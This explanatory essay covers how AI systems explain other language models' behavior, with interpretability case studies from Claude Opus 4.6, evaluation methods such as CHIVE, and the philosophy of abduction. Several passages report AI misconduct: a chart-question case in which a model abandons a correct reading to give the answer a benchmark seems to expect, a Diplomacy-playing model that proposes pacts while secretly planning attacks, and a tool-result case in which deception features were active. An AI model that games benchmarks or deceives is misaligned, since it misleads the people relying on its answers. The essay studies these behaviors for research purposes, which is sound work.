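# Can AI Systems Propose Good Explanations of Other Models' Behavior?

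## What it means to explain a model's behavior

Explaining a model's behavior means saying why a trained AI system produced the output it did. The question usually comes up when an output surprises someone, such as a wrong answer to an easy sum or an unexpected refusal. No programmer wrote the rules that determine a large language model's words. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its output is good, without producing an explanation of what those numbers do. Developers therefore have to work out the reasons afterwards, and they now give parts of that work to other AI systems. The model being explained is the target model. The AI system that proposes explanations is the explainer, or an explainer agent if it can also run experiments.

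### A reply in the wrong language

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, encountered a good example while training Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered prompts written entirely in English in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. The system card for Opus 4.6, a safety report released with the model in February 2026, gives one such prompt, which the model answered in Russian. The user is awake at three in the morning, in despair and drinking vodka, while their mother sleeps in the next room.

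*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model still replied in Russian when "vodka" in the prompt was replaced with "champagne". This tests the explanation most readers will think of first, that the word "vodka" caused the Russian reply. Changing a prompt to see whether the behavior changes is called a counterfactual edit. This edit shows only that the model did not need the word, since another cue might have been enough without it. The stronger evidence against the vodka explanation comes from inside the model and concerns timing.

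A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which carry what the model has extracted from the text so far. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to a recognizable kind of content, such as a country or a programming error. Because the model processes text from left to right, its activations at one word cannot depend on later words. In the vodka prompt, Anthropic found that a feature for Russia, which pushes the model toward words like "Moscow", became active at "next", the sixth word of the message and well before any drink appears. A tool that turns activations into text gave a matching description at the same word. A few words later, it described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian.

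The researchers then looked at five transcripts in which the model had switched languages, one each to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the tool's descriptions referred to the language of the eventual reply long before the reply began, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The language appeared before anything in the prompt could sensibly have suggested it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began to suspect the training data. In fine-tuning, a late stage of training, a model learns from example prompts paired with answers. Perhaps in some pairs the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for traces of the user's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers later found training data like this.

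### Three true answers to one question

Three kinds of explanation can account for the model's answer in Russian. A prompt explanation names something in the input, such as the message's resemblance to English translated from Russian. An internal explanation names something the model computed, such as activations that represented Russian from the sixth word onward and led to a reply in Russian. A training explanation says how the model came to behave this way, for example that fine-tuning had rewarded it for answering translated prompts in their original language.

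All three explanations can be true at once, because they describe different parts of the same causal chain. Training created the habit, something in the prompt's wording triggered it, and the activations carried the effect to the reply. The evidence for them is uneven. The malformed pairs exist, but the decisive test would be to retrain the model without them and see whether the switching stops. The prompt explanation is the vaguest, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the cues as subtle and spurious, which doesn't identify the words that carried them.

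The same division applies beyond language switching. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses it to sort the technical methods for explaining a single output. The methods differ only in what they score: feature attribution scores parts of the input, data attribution scores training examples, and component attribution scores parts of the model. (Here a "feature" is a piece of the input, but people who study activations use the word differently.) *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) draws a similar distinction by adapting the four questions that the zoologist Niko Tinbergen posed about animal behavior in 1963, which separate a behavior's mechanism from its development. For example, a bird may sing because certain nerve cells produce the song and also because it learned the song from its father,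 so finding one explanation doesn't refute the other.

Internal explanations can also cover more than a single active feature. A circuit is a set of components inside a model that together carry out a task, and describing a circuit means showing how those components produced the output. In one example from the Opus 4.6 system card, researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 as the tool's result. Features related to deception were active in the transcript, so the model might have been lying. But when Anthropic traced the connections between features, it found that the model had already computed 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result had outweighed the tool's. The deception features became active only after the model had given its answer.

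A true explanation may still answer a different question from the one somebody asked. The philosopher Peter Lipton pointed out that many why-questions contain a hidden contrast. In his example, a rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass (Lipton 2000, *Inference to the Best Explanation*). Similarly, malformed training pairs explain why the model answered in Russian rather than English, but not why it answered in Russian rather than Korean, since the same fault presumably caused the Korean replies too. Explaining why it chose Russian over Korean requires knowing the prompt and how the model interpreted it.

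Not all researchers use the word "explanation" for all three. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) reserve it for claims about behavior that can be tested by editing the prompt, and they explicitly exclude internal computation and training data. Under that definition, the discovery that settled the Russian case would not count as an explanation. The restriction is reasonable for an experiment, but it means that a score for "explaining behavior" may cover only one of the three things a developer wants to know.

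### Guessing and choosing

The step from a Russian reply to a suspicion about training data is an abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term. In his account, someone observes a surprising fact, C, that would be expected if some hypothesis, A, were true, so "there is reason to suspect that A is true." Here C is the Russian reply and A is the malformed data. The conclusion is deliberately weak, since it means only that A is worth testing.

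Peirce thought of abduction as the source of new ideas, but his schema has trouble supporting this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* recounts Harry Frankfurt's 1958 objection that A already appears in the second premise, so somebody must have thought of A before the reasoning starts. Frankfurt also rejected the reading of abduction as a filter that picks out which existing ideas deserve a test, because indefinitely many hypotheses would account for any given fact and the filter would let nearly all of them through. One can reply that few of those hypotheses would explain the fact satisfactorily, but this defends abduction only as a filter. The schema still doesn't show where the idea of malformed pairs came from.

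Philosophers today mostly use "abduction" in a stronger sense, to mean inference to the best explanation, a phrase Gilbert Harman introduced in 1965. On his account, one infers that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis would, and one must be able to reject the rivals first. Harman listed some qualities that make an explanation better (it is simpler, is more plausible, explains more, or is less ad hoc) but did not elaborate. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, a recent commentary on his paper, stresses that he was describing warranted inference, and that working scientists sometimes adopt an explanation without having considered any rival. Likewise, an explainer that returns the first hypothesis that fits the facts has not made the comparison needed to conclude that it is true.

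Lipton distinguished two senses of "best" explanation: the likeliest, which is most probably true, and the loveliest, which would give the most understanding if it were true. For example, saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is almost certainly correct but tells us almost nothing. The equivalent for Opus 4.6 would be that it replied in Russian because it had a tendency to switch languages. An explainer rewarded only for being right could keep giving explanations like these. Lipton held that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, judging an explanation probable because it has scope, precision or a mechanism, or because it unifies and simplifies. He was optimistic that the two match in science. They may not match in explanations of language models. The vodka theory is simple and specific and appeals to a familiar association, but those qualities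 are not good evidence that it is true.

Lipton also noticed that explanations do not always compete. A chemist can accept both the dormitive power of opium and a molecular account of it, and a developer can accept both a prompt explanation and a training explanation. Harman, in *Competition for Evidential Support*, observes that competing hypotheses need not contradict each other, and he calls the principles that determine when they compete obscure. For example, "The model reacted to the vodka" and "the model reacted to the phrasing" could both be true, but they compete for support because once we know the phrasing is enough to cause the reaction, we have much less reason to bring in the vodka.

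Explaining a model's behavior involves two separate jobs, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the other. Hypothesis generation means producing a list of candidate explanations that contains the right one. Hypothesis discrimination means telling which candidate on the list is right. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, though they call the second job selection. They criticize the field for blurring the two. Some studies give a model a fixed set of hypotheses to rank and others ask it to write one from scratch, but researchers call both tasks abduction.

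Being good at judging explanations does not help if nobody has proposed the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) discusses this danger, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". If nobody had thought of malformed pairs, even a careful ranking of the other candidates would have selected a wrong explanation. In the Russian case, an AI tool supplied the clue, but people formed the hypothesis and looked for the data. Karvonen and colleagues note that researchers often recommend such tools for generating hypotheses because the tools' output is too unreliable to settle anything. However, they also found that a language model could guess the cause in this case from a description of the behavior.

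### What counts as a good explanation

People who call an explanation good may mean at least five different things. They may mean that it is true, or that it is complete, leaving out no important cause. They may mean that it lets readers predict what the model will do on other inputs, or that it tells a developer what to change to repair the model. They may also mean that it is persuasive, in that readers find it coherent and are inclined to believe it.

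Persuasiveness is the easiest of the five to measure, since one only has to ask the reader, but the vodka theory shows that it guarantees little else. The theory is false in its natural reading, because the Russia feature was active before the word appeared and the reply stayed Russian without it. It is also far from complete, since it omits the training data and doesn't explain the transcripts in Korean or Spanish. Anyone who used it for prediction would have wrongly expected an English reply to the champagne version. It would also mislead a developer trying to fix the problem, who might add training examples in which English speakers mention vodka and get English answers, then consider the problem solved without removing the malformed pairs.

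An explanation can also meet one of the other four criteria without meeting another. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme case of a model's raw weights, which are a perfectly faithful account of how it decides, though no human could use them to predict any of its answers.

Truth is the sense people care about most, but it is the hardest to check because nobody knows the real cause of most behavior. Usefulness for prediction is easier to check, by using the explanation to predict the model's answers, running the model, and counting how many predictions were correct. Chen and colleagues measure this as counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets an observer predict the target model's behavior on changed inputs. Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. An observer who relies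 on this explanation will expect the model to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" as well. If the model answers no, the explanation has misled the observer about the model, regardless of whether its claim about birds is true.

The procedure has three steps. A language model first writes a set of related questions that the explanation seems to bear on. An observer then decides, for each question, whether the explanation implies an answer and which one; questions on which it implies nothing drop out. Finally the target model answers the questions that remain. Call the remaining set S, the observer's prediction for a question x h(x), and the model's actual answer M(x). Then

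precision = (number of questions x in S with h(x) = M(x)) / (number of questions in S)

generality = 1 − (average similarity between two different questions in S)

The second number is needed because an explanation can be precise by being narrow. "Muslims do not consume pork" applies to fewer questions than "humans do not consume meat", so it has fewer chances to be wrong.

In 2023 Chen and colleagues applied this to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with each model explaining its own answers. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, GPT-4 said yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it said no. On yes-or-no questions the explanations reached a precision of about 80 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Precision did not correlate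 with how plausible people found the explanations, so training a model to give explanations that people approve of might leave them just as misleading.

Those models are long out of date, and researchers have since made the measure more rigorous. The 2023 design didn't measure how well an observer would have done without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does this by having human users and language models predict twice, before and after they see the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues use a related comparison for interpretability tools. They ask an AI predictor whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behavior, and count only the uplift, the improvement over the same predictor working from the transcript alone.

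Both versions favor explanations that refer to the prompt. An observer told that the fine-tuning data contained translated prompts with untranslated replies could say very little about whether a new English message would trigger the switch. Most test questions would drop out of S, so the explanation would score very low even though it told Anthropic which data to fix.

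## Stating the behavior that needs explaining

The question "Why did the model reply in Russian?" leaves out much of what an explainer needs to know, such as whether the model did it once or almost every time, and whether a reply counts if it starts in English and switches to Russian halfway. Until someone settles these points, no experiment can show that editing the prompt changed the behavior, because nobody has defined what would count as a change.

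One output is also weak evidence that there is a behavior to explain. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Assunção, 2026) reports a small pilot that ran coding agents repeatedly on the same software issues, and the same model often solved an issue in some runs and failed it in others. An explainer that reads one of the failed runs will probably find a mistake in it. But if the model fails that issue four times in ten, the mistake explains only that run, and the developer may have wanted to know why the model fails that often.

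### From a surprise to a yes-or-no question

Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) that finds surprising behaviors and makes them measurable. Its prompts come mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. WildChat contains large groups of near-identical automated requests, so the researchers keep at most five prompts that begin with the same 100 characters. They also drop very short prompts, which tend to get generic replies with little to explain. The target model then answers each remaining prompt 30 times.

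Claude Opus 4.6 then screens for unexpected behavior by reading a prompt with all 30 responses and rating how unexpected the behavior is from 1 to 5. A behavior passes if it scores at least 3 and occurs in at least 30 percent of the responses. For each behavior that passes, Opus writes a short summary, a "why" question for the explainer agent, and a yes-or-no question that a reader can answer from a single response.

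For example, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma's response gave the range as 2 to 9. The yes-or-no question was whether the response describes the range as ending at or near max. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as the judge model (a model that classifies responses or grades explanations), answered yes for 26 of the 30 responses. The surprise "Gemma misread some code" can therefore be stated more precisely as "Gemma gives this wrong range 87 percent of the time".

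CHIVE keeps the yes-or-no question fixed after screening. Whenever the explainer agent edits the prompt, Sonnet applies the same question to a new batch of responses, so the rates from all the experiments are comparable. If the agent could reword the question along the way, it might count every wrong range at first and later count only ranges that end at max. The rate would then fall even if Gemma made as many mistakes as before, and the agent would attribute the drop to its latest edit. An agent with a favorite hypothesis and some freedom in how to count could do this without intending to deceive. Researchers name a clinical trial's main outcome in advance for much the same reason.

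The drawback is that any flaw in the question affects every measurement. In the randomNum case, the answer is "no" if the response gives the correct range, but also if it doesn't mention the range at all. An edit that merely led Gemma to leave out the range would therefore appear to fix the behavior. CHIVE partly guards against this by having a judge model review each finished investigation, including whether the question captures the behavior fairly.

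Screening took more manual work than any other stage, although it accounts for only about $0.20 of the $1.90 in model fees for a full investigation. It is hard to specify what counts as "unexpected". When Karvonen and colleagues gave the screener only a written rubric, it flagged dull behaviors and too many of the same sort. They read what it flagged and revised its instructions over many rounds, and they assembled 185 examples, five of which accompany each request.

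CHIVE's behaviors are natural in that nobody planted them, but the screener selected them to match its designers' idea of a surprise, so they are not a random sample of what models do. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that most are fairly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. They suggest using the screener to find other behaviors, including flattery of the user and signs that a model suspects a test.

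Some measurable behaviors still make poor questions. For example, a minor rewording of a prompt may change the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. Karvonen and colleagues filter such cases out of their evaluation because they don't expect anyone to be able to predict the change from any property of the model that people can currently describe.

### How many responses are enough

A rate from 30 responses is only an estimate of how often the model does something. Let p₁ be the true rate on the original prompt, p₂ the true rate on the edited one, and n the number of responses to each. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

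standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

When both rates are near one half and n is 30, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so a change of 30 points is about 2.3 standard errors. CHIVE uses only 10 responses in the smaller runs that produce training data. The standard error there is about 22 points, so the same change is about 1.3 standard errors.

Sampling 30 responses per prompt instead of 10 makes false alarms much less common. Suppose a behavior occurs half the time and an edit has no effect on it. Chance alone will produce a gap of 30 points or more in about 26 percent of comparisons with 10 responses per prompt, and in about 3 percent with 30. Even 3 percent adds up, because the explainer agent runs 10 to 15 experiments on each behavior in the thorough version of the pipeline. If each investigation tested a dozen edits and none had any effect, we would still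 expect about one false alarm every three investigations.

For the evaluation data, Karvonen and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard. They count an edit as changing the behavior only if the rate moves by at least 50 points, and as leaving it unchanged only if the rate moves by 15 points or less. In the example above, chance would produce a 50-point gap less than once in 5,000 comparisons of 30 responses. But a behavior that occurs 30 percent of the time cannot fall by 50 points, so an edit that eliminates it does not count as changing it.

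A pipeline like CHIVE will miss most rare failures, even if they would do serious harm. If a model does something in 2 percent of its responses, more than half of all batches of 30 will contain no instance of it, and collecting ten instances will take about 500 responses. Collecting that many is practical for one behavior that somebody already suspects, but not for a search through thousands of prompts. Karvonen and colleagues hope to extend the method to less frequent behaviors, which would require more responses per prompt.

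### When the behavior is a pattern

Some behaviors show up only across thousands of transcripts, even though no single output is surprising. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Chatrath and Xue, 2026) makes this point about AI agents in commercial use, where some habits lower the quality of the work before any overall metric reveals a problem. Stating such a behavior requires describing how two sets of text differ, such as this month's transcripts and last month's. Nobody can read them all, so models do the reading. One model writes descriptions of possible differences, and other models check whether each description helps them tell which set a new text came from.

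Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried several ways of producing the proposals. They trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and often betray each other. They then asked how its play had changed during training. Each game fills about 50,000 tokens, and the main dataset held 900 games.

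In one approach, Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized each game in about 10,000 tokens and then combined the summaries from each batch of training games. Claude Opus 4.5 read the combined summaries and proposed 14 hypotheses.

In the other approach, the researchers ran the transcripts through a different model, Gemma, and recorded which features became active using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into features. They looked for features that grew more or less common as training went on, and a language model described each one in words. A model then grouped related features into a single hypothesis. For instance, it combined four features for things like empire and royal titles into the hypothesis that the player increasingly adopted a Napoleonic persona. Because these features belong to Gemma, they work as labels for the text and don't show what Qwen computed.

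To test a hypothesis, Yan and colleagues showed three judge models two 250-token excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which was which. The judges answered once without the hypothesis and once with it. A hypothesis counted as significant if it improved their accuracy by more than chance would easily explain (p < 0.05). Separately, three experts on language models that play Diplomacy judged each hypothesis's helpfulness, meaning whether they would want to explore it further.

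| Source of the hypotheses | Significant | Helpfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 3 of 14 (21%) | 0.90 |
| Single features | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0.63 |
| Grouped features | 26 of 29 (90%) | 0.85 |

The experts' favorite hypotheses did worst in the test, but its short excerpts put them at a disadvantage. According to one summary hypothesis, the player proposed pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers. An excerpt of 250 tokens will rarely contain both the pact and the plan. The 21 percent therefore indicates how many of these hypotheses help someone who sees only an excerpt, and a hypothesis could fail this test and still be true. The sample is also small enough that the gap between 21 and 45 percent could be due to chance.

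The 90 percent figure probably makes the grouped features look better than they are. In each pair, the researchers picked one excerpt because it displayed the behavior and drew the other at random. A judge told that imperial talk increases with training will label the excerpt that mentions an emperor as the later one, and will be correct even if the real trend is slight. When Yan and colleagues drew both excerpts at random, the average uplift from feature hypotheses fell only from 8 points to 7. That is reassuring about the average, but the 90 percent comes from the easier test, where one excerpt was picked to show the behavior.

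When 32 volunteers attempted the same task, a hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised their accuracy by 52 points. A hypothesis about switching into foreign languages lowered it by 28 points, and several of the pairs for that hypothesis contained no foreign language. Only one of the summary hypotheses helped the volunteers.

The search also found a surprising behavior that would make a good question for an explainer. The player had begun sending duplicate messages, which is easy to understand because training gave a small bonus for each message. But it had also begun writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which received no reward. A simple keyword search confirmed both behaviors, so an explainer would start with something anyone can count.

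A real difference between two sets of text can come from something other than the behavior in question. Failed coding runs contain more loops of repeated searching than successful ones, but many such warning signs also become more common as tasks get harder. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) accounts for difficulty by comparing each failed run with a successful run on the same task and finding where the two first differ in the code they touch, typically about 20 steps before the failed run ends. Difficulty can predict failure much better than the agent's transcript does. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Assunção found that predictors based on the transcript scored about 0.62, while a score based only on how hard other models had found the issue reached 0.92.

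A pattern described in a model's behavior should appear again on new tasks. *ProbeAgent* (2026) presents a system that checks this. In one example, an agent computes a total but stops without saving the required report. The definition is narrow enough to exclude an agent that tries to save the report but gets an error. The system writes new tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change the setting, then runs the same agent to see if the behavior recurs. This is a stronger check than rereading old transcripts. However, the choice of a trigger is already part of an explanation, and if the trigger is wrong, the new tasks may miss a real behavior.

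### When the answer key is wrong

Many surprising results come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with answer keys, and sometimes the answer key is wrong. An explainer asked why the model got such a question wrong may well give a reason, even though the model's answer was correct.

In November 2026 NVIDIA released AutoFA, an open-source toolkit for finding out why models fail. It reportedly traced 11 percent of the failures on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, to incorrect reference answers, and 8 percent of the failures across four visual benchmarks to defects in the task or the grader. These figures come from Barlark's *AutoFA Asks Why Models Fail. Several Answers Involve Studying for the Test* (2026), an article by an AI model about NVIDIA's own post, so they deserve some caution.

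According to the same account, the wrong keys became apparent only with finer categories. AutoFA starts from a fixed list of failure types, and on one benchmark a single type, "observation failure", covered 89 percent of the cases. A coding agent therefore reads the transcripts, guesses at recurring mechanisms and writes a small program to detect each one. Reviewers found that the toolkit's claims matched the model's behavior in 78 to 90 percent of the cases they checked, so the 11 percent figure is approximate.

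Another CharXiv case shows why it isn't enough to label an answer wrong. The question was which line on a chart stays above the others. The model noticed that the lines cross and that none stays on top, but it reasoned that benchmark questions usually call for naming a line, and it named the yellow one. It did this in all three attempts. The model did misbehave here, and the behavior to explain is that it abandoned a correct reading of the chart.

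Other researchers also set doubtful questions aside before they look for causes. *KLEAR* (2026), which tests models in Korean, sorts 5,808 wrong responses by type of failure and puts 650 in a leftover category that includes unusable outputs and defective questions. *AutoVerifier* (2026) separates a reference answer that is probably wrong from one that is ambiguous and from a question with several valid answers. An explainer should stop if the reference answer is wrong, but if the question was ambiguous, it can still investigate why the model chose the reading it did.

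Models can do some of this sorting themselves. *Verifying the Verifiers* introduces AutoTriage, in which a judge model investigates a failed coding run and decides whether the agent or the task was at fault. The best version could run code and tests. Its agreement with human annotators reached 0.833 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.929 between annotators. Weaker judge models too often blamed the task when the agent was at fault. A screener with that bias would discard genuine agent failures before any explainer received them.

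A wrong answer key can also be the cause of the behavior, if the model was trained on it. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that kept giving a wrong answer to a problem even though its own reasoning had reached the right one. The model had memorized the problem with an incorrect label during training.

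## Proposing candidate explanations

Once someone has stated the behavior precisely, the explainer must propose possible causes. To find out how often the right cause is among them, researchers need behaviors whose causes they already know, and such cases are rare. Karvonen and colleagues used four that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had reported as examples of what their tool for turning activations into text can reveal. If a language model could name the same causes without the tool, the tool would be less useful as a source of ideas.

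### Guessing from a description

The first of the four cases is the Russian replies, which came from malformed training data. The second is the sum for which the model reported its own answer of 491 instead of the tool's 492. The third is the memorized problem with the wrong label, where Opus 4.6 worked out that a triangle had an area of 24 but kept writing 48, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In the fourth, Opus 4.6 is given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and finishes the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The reported cause is that its activations already represent "rabbit" as the planned rhyme at the end of the first line.

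Karvonen and colleagues described each behavior to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 without mentioning its cause, and asked each model for its top five hypotheses. They repeated the request ten times for each model and behavior. They then used Opus 4.8 as a judge to identify the position of the first hypothesis that matched the known cause.

| Behavior | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: first three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: first three |
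|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language switching | 9/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 6/10 |
| Misreported tool result | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Planning in poetry | 2/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
| Answer thrashing | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |

The two models ranked the cause first in 57 of the 80 lists and in the top three in 74. Each model ranked every cause in the top three in at least 60 percent of its lists for that cause. The newer model was not consistently better, and it did much worse on language switching.

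Karvonen and colleagues conclude that choosing between hypotheses deserves more attention than producing them. They expect that, for all but a few unexpected behaviors, a leading model can produce a roughly correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses.

### Is generation easy, then?

The experiment gives some support to this view, but it covers only four behaviors. A model that could guess the causes of only half of all behaviors would still have a one-in-sixteen chance of getting all four right. Asking about each description ten times shows how consistently a model answers, but it doesn't increase the number of behaviors tested.

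The four behaviors are also not a random sample, since each was included because people had already found its cause. Such a test cannot include behaviors whose causes nobody has thought of, and a model that learned from human writing may well fail on exactly those.

The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes. They left the causes out, but the details they chose to include could still hint at the cause. For example, mentioning that only early training versions of Opus 4.6 switched languages would point toward the training data. It would be safer to have someone who doesn't know the cause write the descriptions. Hindsight also affects how obvious a cause seems. Karvonen and colleagues call none of the four very surprising in retrospect, but TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported that the poetry finding contradicted a common belief that language models only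 ever predict the next word.

That article appeared in March 2025, when Anthropic first announced the finding about an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5. Karvonen and colleagues chose Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 because their training data ends before Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, but that does not rule out memory of the original announcement. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives March 2025 as the end of Opus 4.1's training data, so that model could have seen little or nothing about planning in poetry. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 for Opus 4.5, so that model could have learned from about five months of coverage. Opus 4.5 put planning first in seven lists and Opus 4.1 did so in two. Memory would explain that difference, but so would greater ability, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 percent of the time.

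The results also depend heavily on what the judge model accepted as a match. "Something went wrong in the multilingual training data" is close to the truth about the Russian replies, but a developer who read it wouldn't know to look for translated prompts with untranslated answers. If Opus 4.8 accepted guesses this vague, the lists were less useful than the table suggests.

The experiment is also a weak test of the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected wrong labels in the thrashing case before they applied the tool, and the poetry case repeats an earlier result. Language switching and the misreported sum are the only cases in which the tool may have supplied a new idea.

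Finally, two of the four causes concern training data and two concern what the model computed internally. None concerns the prompt, though most of the behaviors that CHIVE investigates depend on something in it, which can be very specific. One model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the agent changed this to "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy. A long prompt contains hundreds of phrases that might matter, so a model that easily guesses training faults may still miss the one that does. Karvonen and colleagues think that many of CHIVE's explanations are partly incorrect or miss important causes, even though the agent ran experiments before settling on them.

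### How much more guesses help

Let p be the probability that a single guess is right. If an explainer makes k independent guesses, the probability that at least one of them is right, called coverage, is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

since (1 − p)^k is the probability that all k are wrong. If p is 2 percent, coverage is 18 percent after 10 guesses and 87 percent after 100. The expectation that 100 guesses will nearly always be enough therefore assumes that p is rarely much below 2 percent.

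The formula assumes that the model makes each guess independently, so it does not fit a list, in which the model avoids repeating earlier items. Opus 4.1 named planning as its first guess in 2 of 10 lists. With p at 0.2, the formula predicts that three guesses will include planning about 49 percent of the time, but 8 of the 10 lists included it.

With only ten lists, some of this gap could be luck. A true rate of 49 percent would produce eight or more hits about one time in twenty. But we should expect a list to do better than independent guesses, which can repeat. If a model has five ideas and is equally likely to think of each, three independent guesses will include any particular idea 49 percent of the time, while three different guesses will include it 60 percent of the time. A list can also include ideas that the model doesn't rank first. Planning was the second or third guess in six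 of the ten lists, so Opus 4.1 seems to have usually had the idea but seldom ranked it first.

The formula can also greatly overestimate coverage if p is an average over many behaviors. For example, if a model always guesses the cause of one behavior in five and never guesses the cause of the other four, its average p is 0.2, and the formula predicts 89 percent coverage after ten guesses. The real coverage is 20 percent, however long the list gets. Estimating coverage for each behavior separately and then averaging avoids this error. The four published cases don't show how common it is for a model to never guess a behavior's cause, because the models found every cause at least some of the time.

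Longer lists also take more work to check. Testing 100 candidates with 30 responses each takes 3,000 responses. At a false-alarm rate of 3 percent, about three of 100 wrong candidates would look right. Success rates from different evaluations are hard to compare unless the evaluations allow the same number of guesses. AuditBench, a benchmark of models with behaviors that researchers planted through training, allows ten.

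### The best of a bad lot

In the answer-thrashing transcript, Opus 4.6 proposed two explanations for why it kept writing 48, and neither was correct. It first put this down to accident and later wrote, "I think a demon has possessed me." Accident is the better explanation, but the real cause was a wrong label in the training data.

Van Fraassen raised the danger of a bad lot in 1989 as an objection to inference to the best explanation. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, restates the objection. Even if the best explanation of something were usually true, we can only choose among the explanations we have come up with. To conclude that the best of these is true, we need the further premise that they include the best explanation there is. Van Fraassen thought it implausible that people have a natural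 gift for thinking of it.

The bad lot objection is more damaging on some readings than on others. Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, argues that the objection requires the true explanation to be more likely off the list than on it. Coverage rates can answer this version, and in the four published cases the true cause was on the list more often than not. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, gives a more modest version, in which we may have no reason to think that any hypothesis on the list is true. This version is harder to answer because a developer who sees a new kind of behavior has no coverage rate for it.

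In one of two replies, Lipton proposed comparing a hypothesis with its own negation. One of the two must be true, so the true hypothesis must be among the candidates. Dellsén objects that a negation usually explains nothing. Suppose you come home to a broken lock and overturned furniture. "Someone broke in" explains the mess and "nobody broke in" doesn't, so the break-in would win the comparison whether or not it happened. Lipton anticipated this problem and suggested comparing the negation with a more detailed version of the hypothesis, such as a break-in at a particular hour. If the detailed version wins, the general one should win too, since it follows from the detailed one. But "nobody broke in" still doesn't explain the mess.

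Lipton's other reply accuses van Fraassen of inconsistency. Van Fraassen's objection grants that scientists are good at ranking theories. Lipton argues that ranking theories well requires background theories that are roughly true, and that scientists got those by generating and ranking earlier theories. So they must also be good at generating true theories. Dellsén thinks this argument confuses two meanings of ranking well. Scientists can rank theories by the available evidence even if their background theories are false. Ranking theories by how close they are to the truth would require true background theories, but scientists cannot reliably rank theories that way. For example, until the 1950s or 1960s, the evidence favored fixed continents over continental drift. Lipton's argument is even weaker for a language model, because its background knowledge comes largely from text that people wrote.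 The model could be good at ranking explanations without having generated a good one.

Jonah Schupbach defends inference to the best explanation by arguing that any form of reasoning can lead to a false conclusion from bad inputs, and that a bad list of candidate explanations is a bad input. Dellsén answers with an example adapted from van Fraassen. You hear scratching and little feet in the wall, and your cheese disappears. You have thought of three explanations: somebody is playing an elaborate prank, you are hallucinating and losing your memory, or the cheese has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, so both premises of the inference are true, yet the conclusion is very improbable, whereas true premises in a valid deduction would have guaranteed a true conclusion.

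Other philosophers accept the objection and change the rule. Musgrave and Lipton require the best explanation to be good enough in its own right, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we still lack a criterion for "good enough". Their rule would exclude the demon but probably not the vodka theory, which sounds reasonable. Theo Kuipers would conclude only that the best candidate is closer to the truth than the others on the list. This conclusion requires no assumption about explanations missing from the list, but it does not justify a developer in changing the training data.

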